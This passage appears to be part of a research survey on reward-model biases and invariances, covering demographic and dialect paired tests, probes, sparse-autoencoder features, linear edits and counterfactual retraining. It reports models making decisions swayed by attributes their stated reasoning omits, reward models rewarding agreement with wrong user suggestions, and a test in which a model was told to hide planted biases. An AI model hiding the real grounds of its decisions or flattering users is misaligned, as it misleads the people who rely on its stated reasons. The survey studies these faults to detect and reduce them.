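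Pathmanathan and Huang, like Zhang and colleagues, already use a reward model's scores to guide their searches, but they look for wrong rankings and high scores rather than ties. Searching for ties would remove the need to name a difference in advance, because the judges would name it afterwards. The judges could still report only what they noticed in the two texts, and, like the original annotators, they would not know facts missing from those texts, such as where the ditch leads.

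## Paired tests with demographic and dialect cues

Most people would want good advice to score the same whoever asks for it. Researchers test this by changing only a cue to someone's identity, such as a name, a stated gender or a dialect, and checking whether a score or decision changes. The effect on training depends on whether the cue is in the question or the answer. If it is in the question, GRPO removes any shift that affects every answer equally, so most of the racial gap that Demir and colleagues measured would not affect a policy. If it is in the answer, GRPO compares the two versions as answers to the same question, and even a small gap pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring one.

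### Identity statements before identical answers

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put the demographic cue in the response. They made two copies of a response and began one with "I am a woman" and the other with "I am a man" or with nothing. A second set of prefixes identified the speaker as black, white or Hispanic. They acknowledge that people rarely write this way, but the prefixes let them change only the stated identity.

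The team trained its own reward models from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. It trained some on HH-RLHF and others on data from four forums in Stanford Human Preferences, including ones on legal advice and human resources. The Stanford dataset pairs comments on the same Reddit post and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. Each reward model read the question and both responses together, in both orders, so that position could not decide the result.

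The first metric, auto-influence, measures how far a prefix's win rate is from the 50% expected if prefixes had no effect. On legal advice, a reward model built from Llama 2 7B ranked "I am a woman" above no prefix in 98.8% of cases and above "I am a man" in 90.5%. It ranked "I am black" above "I am white" in 79.4% of cases.

These figures say little about the size of the effect. The two copies are otherwise identical, so a prefix that always added 0.01 to the score would win every time. The second metric, cross-influence, is more useful here. It puts prefixes before a better and a worse answer and measures the change in accuracy, which was 79% without prefixes:

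| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | Nothing | +9.0 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.1 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |
| Nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |

On the human resources forum, putting "I am a man" before the better answer and "I am a woman" before the worse one cut accuracy to 47.1%, below chance. Adding the same phrase to both answers did not reduce accuracy, so the presence of a phrase does not by itself explain the drop.

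The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man", tended to favour "I am black" over the other racial prefixes, and gave the lowest scores to comments with no prefix. Models trained on HH-RLHF preferred no prefix, and preferred "I am white" to "I am black". Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks unnatural in HH-RLHF because language models wrote its responses. Some of the 98.8% may reflect a general preference for comments that begin with a personal detail. Comparing "woman" with "man" avoids that problem because both comments begin with one.

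Kumar and colleagues also asked the original language models, before any reward training, which copy was better. Their preferences differed, with one strongly preferring "white" to "Hispanic", for example, and another doing the opposite. After training on Reddit comments, the models all had similar preferences, so the team attributes the bias mainly to the data. But Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models survived training on identical data. Both results make sense if the base model determines only the preferences that the training comparisons don't. Upvotes may carry information about comments with personal openings, but preference data probably contain little information about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever.

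As a remedy, the team added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes, each with the original label. The prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The model's preference between "woman" and "man" nearly disappeared, though it still favoured answers with no prefix. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, but by less. The method assumes that a prefix never changes which answer people prefer. That is doubtful on an advice forum, where a woman's own experience may make her answer about maternity leave more useful.

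### Answers in two dialects

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with White Mainstream English (WME), their name for what is often called Standard American English. They took 1,843 questions from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the questions and answers into AAL using fixed rules of grammar and pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked these rules in earlier work, in one case rating translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

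All 17 reward models the team tested ranked the answers less accurately in AAL than in WME. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 models. When someone asked in WME for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred the refusal. When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave the number. The drop might come from unfamiliar text, since replacing letters in 30% of words in reWordBench lowered one model's accuracy by about 6 points. Simply scoring AAL lower cannot explain it, because both answers in each comparison were in the same dialect.

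Mire and colleagues then gave the models the same answer in both dialects. With the rule-based translations, all 17 scored WME higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But with 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, nine models significantly favoured AAL and six favoured WME. The tweets had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers, so they are not a fair test of ordinary use either, but the models consistently penalised AAL only in the rule-based translations, which are less natural.

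They also tested whether reward models encourage a chatbot to reply in the user's dialect. To see what the results imply, suppose a score contains three parts that depend on dialect:

score = f(question) + g(answer) + m if the two dialects match

Here f is a shift for the question's dialect, g is a shift for the answer's dialect, and m is a bonus for matching. When the question was in AAL, the models favoured a WME answer by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. When it was in WME, they favoured a WME answer by 0.62. Therefore

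g(WME) − g(AAL) − m = 0.57

g(WME) − g(AAL) + m = 0.62

which makes the preference for WME answers about 0.6 and the bonus for matching about 0.03. These are rough figures, because each average is scaled by its own standard deviations. They suggest that the models hardly considered the user's dialect when judging the dialect of the reply. Training on such scores would push conversations towards WME whoever was asking.

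Some users may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The preference may start in the language models themselves. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all assigned higher probability to WME continuations than to AAL ones, even after a passage in AAL. In a multiple-choice version, most also chose WME, but Gemma 3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time.

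*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models rating tweets one at a time gave AAL tweets low scores on positive traits more often than WME tweets, and that the bias was worse when the models compared tweets side by side. The reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained read both answers together, so their results may overstate the bias of reward models that score each answer separately.

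### Questions in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) changed only the dialect of the question, keeping the correct answer fixed, in 1,200 problems in algorithms, mathematics, logic and planning. It found no uniform penalty. Eight of ten reward models had an average score gap that differed significantly from zero, with five favouring questions in WME and three favouring questions in AAL. Across all models, the gap favoured WME by 0.43 points for algorithms and AAL by 0.14 for planning. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any subject. Of two reward models from the same developer, one built from the base version of Llama 8B favoured WME by 0.41 points, and one built from the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL by 0.19.

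The two studies measure different parts of the score. Mire and colleagues mostly compared answers to the same question, which reveals g and m. Yang compared the same answer under two questions, which mainly reveals f. Comparisons between answers to the same question do not constrain f, so there was no reason to expect its sign to be consistent. A reward model can consistently favour WME answers while its scores for WME and AAL questions differ in no consistent direction.

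Yang warns that biases in reward models carry over into deployed models. GRPO would cancel f, so these gaps alone do not show that a policy would serve AAL speakers worse. The gaps would matter if a developer used the scores to choose which conversations to keep as training data.

A near-zero average can also hide gaps in individual pairs. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, one of the two models with no significant average gap, had an average of −0.03, but its test statistic implies that the individual gaps had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. This model's scores vary widely in general, but they clearly changed with the dialect of the question.

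Yang also used Christian and colleagues' method of scoring isolated words and fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in WME texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that the models penalise dialect in context but not word by word. But the two lists do not match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat a whole answer in AAL.

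Yang's tests of language models do help show whether AAL causes errors only because it is unfamiliar text. On the same reasoning problems, AAL phrasing lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. This makes it less likely that unfamiliarity alone explains the 4-point drop in reward models, though neither study included the same control for reward models.

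### Decisions that the stated reasoning does not explain

A finished policy often writes out its reasoning before it decides, and a reader may assume the policy ignored any attribute that the reasoning doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for attributes that change decisions without appearing among the stated reasons.

A language model first reads 30 sample inputs, without seeing the tested model's responses, and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. Another model writes two versions of each input, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A judge then discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.

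Next, the tested model decides each case. The search counts only pairs in which the decision flips. If an attribute had no effect, flips in the two directions would be equally common, and McNemar's test checks whether one direction is significantly more common. The threshold is stricter when more attributes are tested. Finally, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a reason. The search reports an attribute only if at most 30% of the responses in flipped pairs cite it.

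The team tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, judged 2,500 loan applications and considered 1,500 university applicants:

| Task | Attribute that raised the acceptance rate | Models | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
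| Hiring | Black, or a name associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

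Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overshot, but say they have no direct evidence for this. Their tests cannot separate the influence of a reward model from that of other training. The reward model that Demir and colleagues tested leaned the other way, towards white people and men, so we cannot assume that a policy will share the direction of a reward model's bias.

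The Spanish result shows how hard it is to identify what a model reacted to, because it could reflect a preference for multilingual applicants or for an ethnic group. The team therefore tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points for one model and had little effect on the rest. This suggests a preference based on ethnicity, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

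About a third of the 52 reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all passed the stricter McNemar test. The intervals are probably too wide because they come from a formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing. As a check on the search, the team planted 40 biases and told a model to hide them. The search found 34.

The absence of an attribute from the search results is no evidence that the model is invariant to it. With typical sample sizes, the search could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points. It also leaves out any attribute that the model's responses openly cite, however large the effect. In one hiring test, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the search excluded it because 79% of the responses mentioned it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases partly because its responses often discussed demographics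 openly. One racial attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's.

### Different cues for the same group

Each of these tests uses a particular cue to stand for a group, and another cue might have given a different result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue on three language models. They signalled race through first names, AAL, earlier conversations or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", and used all of these except AAL to signal gender. The 14.8 million prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender.

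In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. The same was true for gender. For race, the direction of the gap from a single cue differed from the majority direction across cues in 32.4% of cases. The choice of cue affected a model's responses more than the group it represented. Changes in responses had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users when the cue was of the same kind, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

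AAL differed most from the other cues. OLMo 2 never guessed from AAL that a user was Black, yet its responses changed more with dialect than the other two models' did. It seems to have reacted to the wording without inferring race. The same could be true of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested. Such a reaction would still disadvantage people who write in AAL, but removing a model's reaction to racial labels would not necessarily help them.

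Names used as cues may signal class as well as race, and in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues they usually produced little difference between groups. The studies of reward models above used stated identities and dialects, so they don't show how the same models would respond to names. The studies also varied one kind of cue at a time, whereas a real user might have a name associated with one group and write in a dialect associated with another.

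Testing in other languages and dialects is limited. Yang scored isolated words from Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, but tested whole questions only in AAL and WME. When Arcuschin and colleagues applied their method to an earlier study of GPT-3.5, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. A result in American English is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model would treat a question in Scots.

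All these designs also use cases where identity should make no difference, or assume that it makes none. They can detect a model that reacts to gender when it shouldn't, but a model that ignored gender completely would pass, even if it gave a man and a woman the same advice about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Finding that error requires pairs in which the right answer changes with the person. Someone has to decide which pairs those are, and the section on intended invariances discusses that decision.

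## Inspecting reward models from the inside

A paired test can show that two answers get the same score, but not why. The reward model may have computed the difference between them and given it no weight, or it may never have computed the difference. Researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model to tell these cases apart.

### Represented but unused

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After the last token of a response, the network holds a list of up to several thousand numbers, its final hidden state. Most reward models turn that list into a score in a single step, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, write as

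r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. This step is called a linear readout. Two answers tie whenever w · (h₁ − h₂) is zero, even if their hidden states are far apart.

Suppose h had only two numbers, one for clarity and one for harm to the neighbour, and w were (1, 0):

| Answer | Hidden state (clarity, harm) | Score |
|---|---|---|
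| Waste site, clear | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Waste site, vague | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Ditch, clear | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ditch, vague | (1, 1) | 1 |

The readout doesn't use harm, but the hidden states still separate the ditch answers from the waste-site answers. A probe can detect this difference. The simplest probe is the average hidden state of examples with an attribute minus the average of examples without it. The ditch answers average (1.5, 1) and the waste-site answers (1.5, 0), so the probe p is (0, 1), and p · h gives the amount of harm in any answer. The product w · p shows how much the score depends on that direction. Here it is zero, so the harm represented in the hidden states doesn't affect the score.

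Suppose the network had never computed harm. Each ditch answer would then have the same hidden state as the matching waste-site answer, so no probe could separate them. The scores would be the same as in the table, but the repair would be different. If the model does compute harm, changing w to (1, −2) lowers the clear ditch answer from 2 to 0, and a modest number of comparisons might be enough to train that weight. If it doesn't, no change to the readout helps, and the developer has to retrain the layers beneath it, or supply the missing fact if the text never mentioned where the ditch leads.

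We can learn less from a probe about how the invariance arose. If the two responses in each training pair were always equally harmful, the weight on harm would have stayed at its starting value and the base model's representation of harm would have survived. But training could also have pushed the weight to zero because annotators were indifferent to harm, and the hidden states would look the same.

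### Scoring every one-token answer

Scoring every possible answer avoids having to choose which ones to compare. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for one-token answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The method uses only the scores, but it covers every one-token answer to that question.

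Christian and colleagues matched the tokens to a standard list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). In eight of the ten models, the score rose faster with the rating among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished more sharply among good answers than among bad ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators are asked which response is better, never which is worse. They suggest, but did not test, that this may leave reward models insensitive to differences among harmful answers.

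Some tokens scored badly as answers to opposite questions. In a search over short token sequences, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the greatest and the worst thing ever. One model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score for the greatest thing, ranking it among fragments of computer code. The team suspects that words for minority groups appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety data, so the models learn to penalise the words themselves.

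A low score for such a strange reply is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the team compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of about 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among the users and 6,591st on average among the models. The models' rankings agreed with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.55) more than with the users' (0.29). The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

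Common words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this held for two models when the question asked for the best thing, five when it asked for the greatest and eight when it asked for the worst. A word's frequency in English has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, but it does help a language model predict text. Christian and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference came from the base model.

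### How long inherited values last

Christian and colleagues found the split between Gemma's "Love" and Llama's "Freedom" in their 2025 token search. In a 2026 follow-up, they measured such differences using 263 words that psychologists had classified. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends". Across 54 versions of the question, the two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in how they ranked each kind of word. For the Gemma models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

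To measure the same split in the underlying language models, the team treated the difference between two of them as a reward, much as DPO does with a policy and its reference model. The implied reward for turning model p into model q is proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant for each prompt. This measure is erratic for tokens that neither model would ever write. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under p and one in a million under q gets a log ratio of 13.8, though nobody would ever see it. So the team weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

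½(p + q)(log q − log p)

By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that best distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly widened as the models grew.

The team then trained its own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. How much of it remained at the end depended on the amount of data and on the models:

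| Reward models | Preference pairs | Difference between families at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen compared with either | 100,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, from another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The last pair came from developers who added a training term that preserves the base model's ability to write text. That term may also preserve the base model's values, but the comparison changes too many things at once to be sure. Adding more preference pairs helped, so they probably carried a little information about agency and communion, spread thinly. An ignored consideration that came up less often would presumably need even more data.

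### Sparse features inside a reward model

Probes and word lists require someone to name an attribute first. Sparse autoencoders, which an earlier section described for preference datasets, can also break a reward model's hidden states into features without a predefined list of attributes. Researchers can then set one feature to zero, rebuild the hidden state, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the score changes.

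*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, was an early attempt to inspect a reward model from the inside. It extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and raised it for thanks and for admitting that the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised its score, which confirmed the effect of thanks without changing the model's features.

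The features never accounted for the whole change in score, and features for film titles and famous people did not yield working prompts. One commenter asked whether just reading high-scoring answers would have revealed as much. Another found that web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 training pairs and only in the chosen response in 199, which could explain the penalty. The post examined only the 2,000 pairs with the widest score gaps. This is a sensible way to find what moves the score, but it leaves out pairs that the model failed to tell apart.

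In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to make reward models ignore formatting. They generated 500 answers, each with and without Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. They picked the ten features that rose most consistently with Markdown and set them to zero. They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, the benchmark of small errors in which either the right or the wrong answer may have the more elaborate style. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate and fell by 1.0 when the styles matched. It fell by 5.1 when the right answer was more elaborate, because the models had lost a cue that used to help them.

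All six models came from the same Llama base, so Sun and colleagues could also apply the features found in one of them, a Skywork model, to the others:

| Reward model and features removed | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, none | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu, its own features | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu, Skywork's features | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
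| Allen AI base model, none | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| Allen AI base model, its own features | 81.3% | 71.8% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI base model, Skywork's features | 72.4% | 70.1% | 52.3% |

Removing Skywork's features greatly changed the Tulu model, which afterwards did slightly better when the right answer was the plainer one. It barely helped the Allen AI model when the wrong answer was elaborate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models share representations of formatting but differ in how much their scores depend on them. This is an example of the distinction between representing a difference and using it, although the features may also carry information about structure that some of the models use to judge content.

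The autoencoders came from the base language model, and they could rebuild the reward models' hidden states accurately only in the first ten layers. In later layers, the errors grew by orders of magnitude, probably because reward training had changed those layers. The autoencoders could detect formatting because the network encodes it early, mostly in layers one to three. A judgement about harm to a neighbour would more likely form in the later layers, which the autoencoders could not describe.

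*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained new autoencoders on the reward models themselves. GPT-4o reworded pairs of answers, focusing on the words that most affected the score, until the reward model reversed its ranking. A small classifier was then tested on distinguishing the reworded pairs from the originals using the reward model's internal activity in layer 12. On HH-RLHF, its accuracy was 51–56% with the raw hidden states, close to guessing, and 92–95% with sparse features.

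The sparse features are calculated from those same hidden states, so the states already contained information about the rewording. The raw-state classifier probably missed it partly because the hidden states had been averaged over the whole response, whereas the autoencoder extracted features from each token before averaging. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network never represented a difference. The successful classifier's result also needs careful interpretation, because the classifier may have recognised GPT-4o's rewriting style rather than whatever made the ranking flip.

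Detecting the problem was much easier than fixing it. A correction learned from the sparse features restored the right ranking for only 20–65% of the reworded HH-RLHF pairs, depending on the model. It restored 81–100% when the change was a stock phrase, such as a warning that the better answer might be harmful.

### Biases that a linear edit can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, worked directly on the final hidden state, without an autoencoder. They found a probe p for each bias by subtracting averages, scaled it to length one, and removed that direction from every answer:

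h′ = h − (p · h)p

The score changes by −(w · p)(p · h). If the readout ignores the direction, w · p is zero and nothing happens. Otherwise the score becomes exactly invariant to it, which makes the edit a way of creating an invariance on purpose. The team calls it mechanistic reward shaping and tried it on five reward models:

| Bias | What the reward models did | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers; newer ones tended to mark them down even when correct | Much smaller |
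| Uncertainty | Preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge | Smaller in all five |
| Position | Favoured certain places in a list of options | Smaller in three |
| Agreement | Chose a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24–63% of cases | No gain without a loss elsewhere |

The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, but some of the models ended up preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones. When Fein and colleagues applied the edits for length, position and uncertainty together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They had set the acceptable loss at 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on that benchmark, so a much more damaging edit could have passed.

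Agreement with the user was harder to correct because the user is sometimes right. The team used only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so giving in to a wrong suggestion was clearly an error. But removing the agreement direction also made the models less likely to choose the right answer when the user had suggested it. The team also classed sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to correction, though its correlations with the score averaged only about 0.1.

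The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the examples for the harm probe are the clear ditch answer, (2, 1), and the vague waste-site answer, (1, 0). Their difference is (1, 1), which mixes clarity with harm. Removing that direction from the model whose weights were (1, 0) changes its score from

clarity

to

½ × clarity − ½ × harm

An edit meant to remove harm from the score halved the weight on clarity and made a model that had ignored harm start to penalise it. The unintended penalty is welcome, but if the correlation had been the opposite, the edit would have made the model reward harm. Fein and colleagues also warn that removing one direction can redirect a bias instead of eliminating it.

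The right strength for an edit also differs between models. The team measured how strongly a reward model's preference for "confidence: high" after an answer correlated with getting the question right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another built on Llama, presumably because the directions in the Llama model held information about whether the answer was correct.

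These results count against the claim in *SteerRM* that removing a bias requires sparse features. Sun and colleagues based that claim on their attempt with raw hidden states, which brought overall accuracy close to chance. But they subtracted the same amount from every answer at several layers, regardless of how much formatting the answer had. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained, at the last layer, and lost less than a point of accuracy.

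BIASREDUCER edits w and leaves the hidden state unchanged. It learns a direction for each of several listed attributes, such as length and confidence, then chooses which to correct on a new dataset without knowing the preferred answers. On the RM-Bench questions with more elaborate wrong answers, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. Both methods require someone to list the attribute beforehand.

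### Do the labels fit?

A reward model could also be built so that its score comes with an explanation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama model in half, attached a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer, and trained a readout on its features. The score is then

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … 

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. Only a small share of the features are active for any answer, so a reader can list everything that contributed to its score. This did not cost accuracy. The larger version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a Skywork model trained on similar data.

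The list is only as informative as its feature names, and some of them fit poorly. GPT-4o named each feature from passages that activated it. A feature called "ethical considerations", which raises the score, responds to advice about never requesting sensitive information by email, but also to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature called "derogatory and offensive", which lowers the score, responds to a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. In *SteerRM*, a language model described one feature as marking sections that highlight the key attributes of something, but in the examples it responds to the double asterisks that produce bold type.

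Zhang and colleagues took the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions in RewardBench 2 and hardly changed for everything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. The formula guarantees that scores change wherever the feature is active, so the test adds evidence about where the feature is active. A feature that responded to the usual wording of a refusal, rather than to safety, could produce the same pattern.

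The same doubt applies to reward models with several labelled readouts, or heads, each trained on separate ratings of a quality such as helpfulness or verbosity. Zhang and colleagues object that a head's label doesn't show which features the head relies on. If raters gave long answers higher marks for helpfulness, the helpfulness head can predict their ratings partly by measuring length. Testing it on new ratings from the same raters would not expose this. A proper check requires changing only the labelled quality and seeing whether that head's score changes while the other heads' scores don't.

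Liu and colleagues build part of this check into the training of BIASREDUCER. They use natural differences in word count to train one internal number to track length, and deliberately lengthened and shortened answers to set which way it should move. A separate term captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that traces of the rewriting do not count as length. The label "length" is therefore better supported than a name chosen from a few passages, but qualities such as harm to third parties are much harder to vary on their own.

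In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test explanations written in ordinary language. Given two answers, a language model proposes specific behaviours, such as giving a worked example, that might explain why one scored higher. The method then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The method then trains the explainer with DPO, using explanations that pass as the preferred examples and an equal number that fail as the rejected ones.

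Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35–38% of the time, and the trained explainers' passed 38–48% of the time. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, a quarter would pass by chance. Even the best explainer's accounts, though plausible, failed at least one test more than half the time. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures, because anything else it improved would help an explanation pass the first test and hurt it in the second. RATE's double rewrite was designed to solve this problem. The trained explainers did usually pass the first test more often than the second.

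### Looking for what the score leaves out

All these methods start from differences that change the score, so a difference the reward model ignores is ranked last or left out. The 2024 blog post kept the pairs with the widest score gaps and then the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. BIASREDUCER ranks attributes partly by how strongly they vary with the score. RewardExplainer considers only behaviours that might explain why one answer beat another.

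The same tools could be used in the other direction. In a readout built from sparse features, a feature that is uncorrelated with the rest contributes

w² × variance of z

to the variance of the score. To find candidates for excessive invariance, we would look for features whose activity varies a lot between answers but whose weight is close to zero. People would then read examples and decide whether the difference ought to matter. Most such features would probably be trivial, such as a habit of punctuation, but one that tracked harm to bystanders would be an important find. Multiplying its weight, as Zhang and colleagues did for safety, would do nothing if the weight were exactly zero, so a developer would have to set a new one.

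A paired test would still have to confirm each candidate, because many small weights can add up to a large effect. The blog post, for example, found several overlapping features for parts of web addresses. RewardExplainer's failed explanations are another source of candidates. Each describes a difference that a language model predicted would affect the score, but that did not change it as predicted. The method checks only the direction of the change, so someone would have to measure its size before calling the reward model invariant to that difference.

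If the network never computed a difference between two answers, none of this would reveal it, because the difference would not appear among the features. To find such a difference, people would have to compare answers whose hidden states are nearly identical, as in the stricter version of the search for ties.

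## Retraining reward models on counterfactual examples

Inspecting a reward model can show that it ignores a difference, but not whether other training data would have made it respond to that difference. Retraining tests this. In a procedure called counterfactual data augmentation, researchers choose an attribute, build pairs of answers that differ in that attribute and as little else as possible, label the pairs, retrain the model on them, and measure whether the attribute affects its scores differently.

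Marking one answer in a counterfactual pair as better teaches the reward model to respond to the attribute that differs between the two answers, while marking the pair as a tie teaches it to ignore that attribute. Kumar and colleagues instead added identity statements to responses at random and kept the original labels.

Even if retraining on the new examples changes the scores, the original data may not have caused the problem, because the new examples might equally correct a tendency that came from the base model.

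### What a tie teaches

Let m be the gap between the scores of two answers, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The losses for the two kinds of label are

Preference: −log σ(m)

Tie: −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The tie loss is the average of the losses for the two opposite preferences. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.55 when they differ by 3. Its slope is ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the scores, so the slope is zero when the scores are equal. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning*, a tie therefore provides no training signal to a model that already scores the two answers equally.

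The preference loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training keeps widening it. Suppose a reward model overvalues bullet points, and we add pairs in which the answer with bullet points always loses. Training first reduces the bonus for bullet points, then removes it, and then turns it into a penalty. Only limited training or opposing examples will leave bullet points with neither a bonus nor a penalty.

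### Five attributes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. For the first three, they used real questions from a public chatbot site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, most of them written by people.

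GPT-4o wrote the answers and, following RATE, rewrote each one twice, first to exaggerate the attribute and then to remove it. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers for four of the attributes. For vagueness, they were three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

The team defined two measures:

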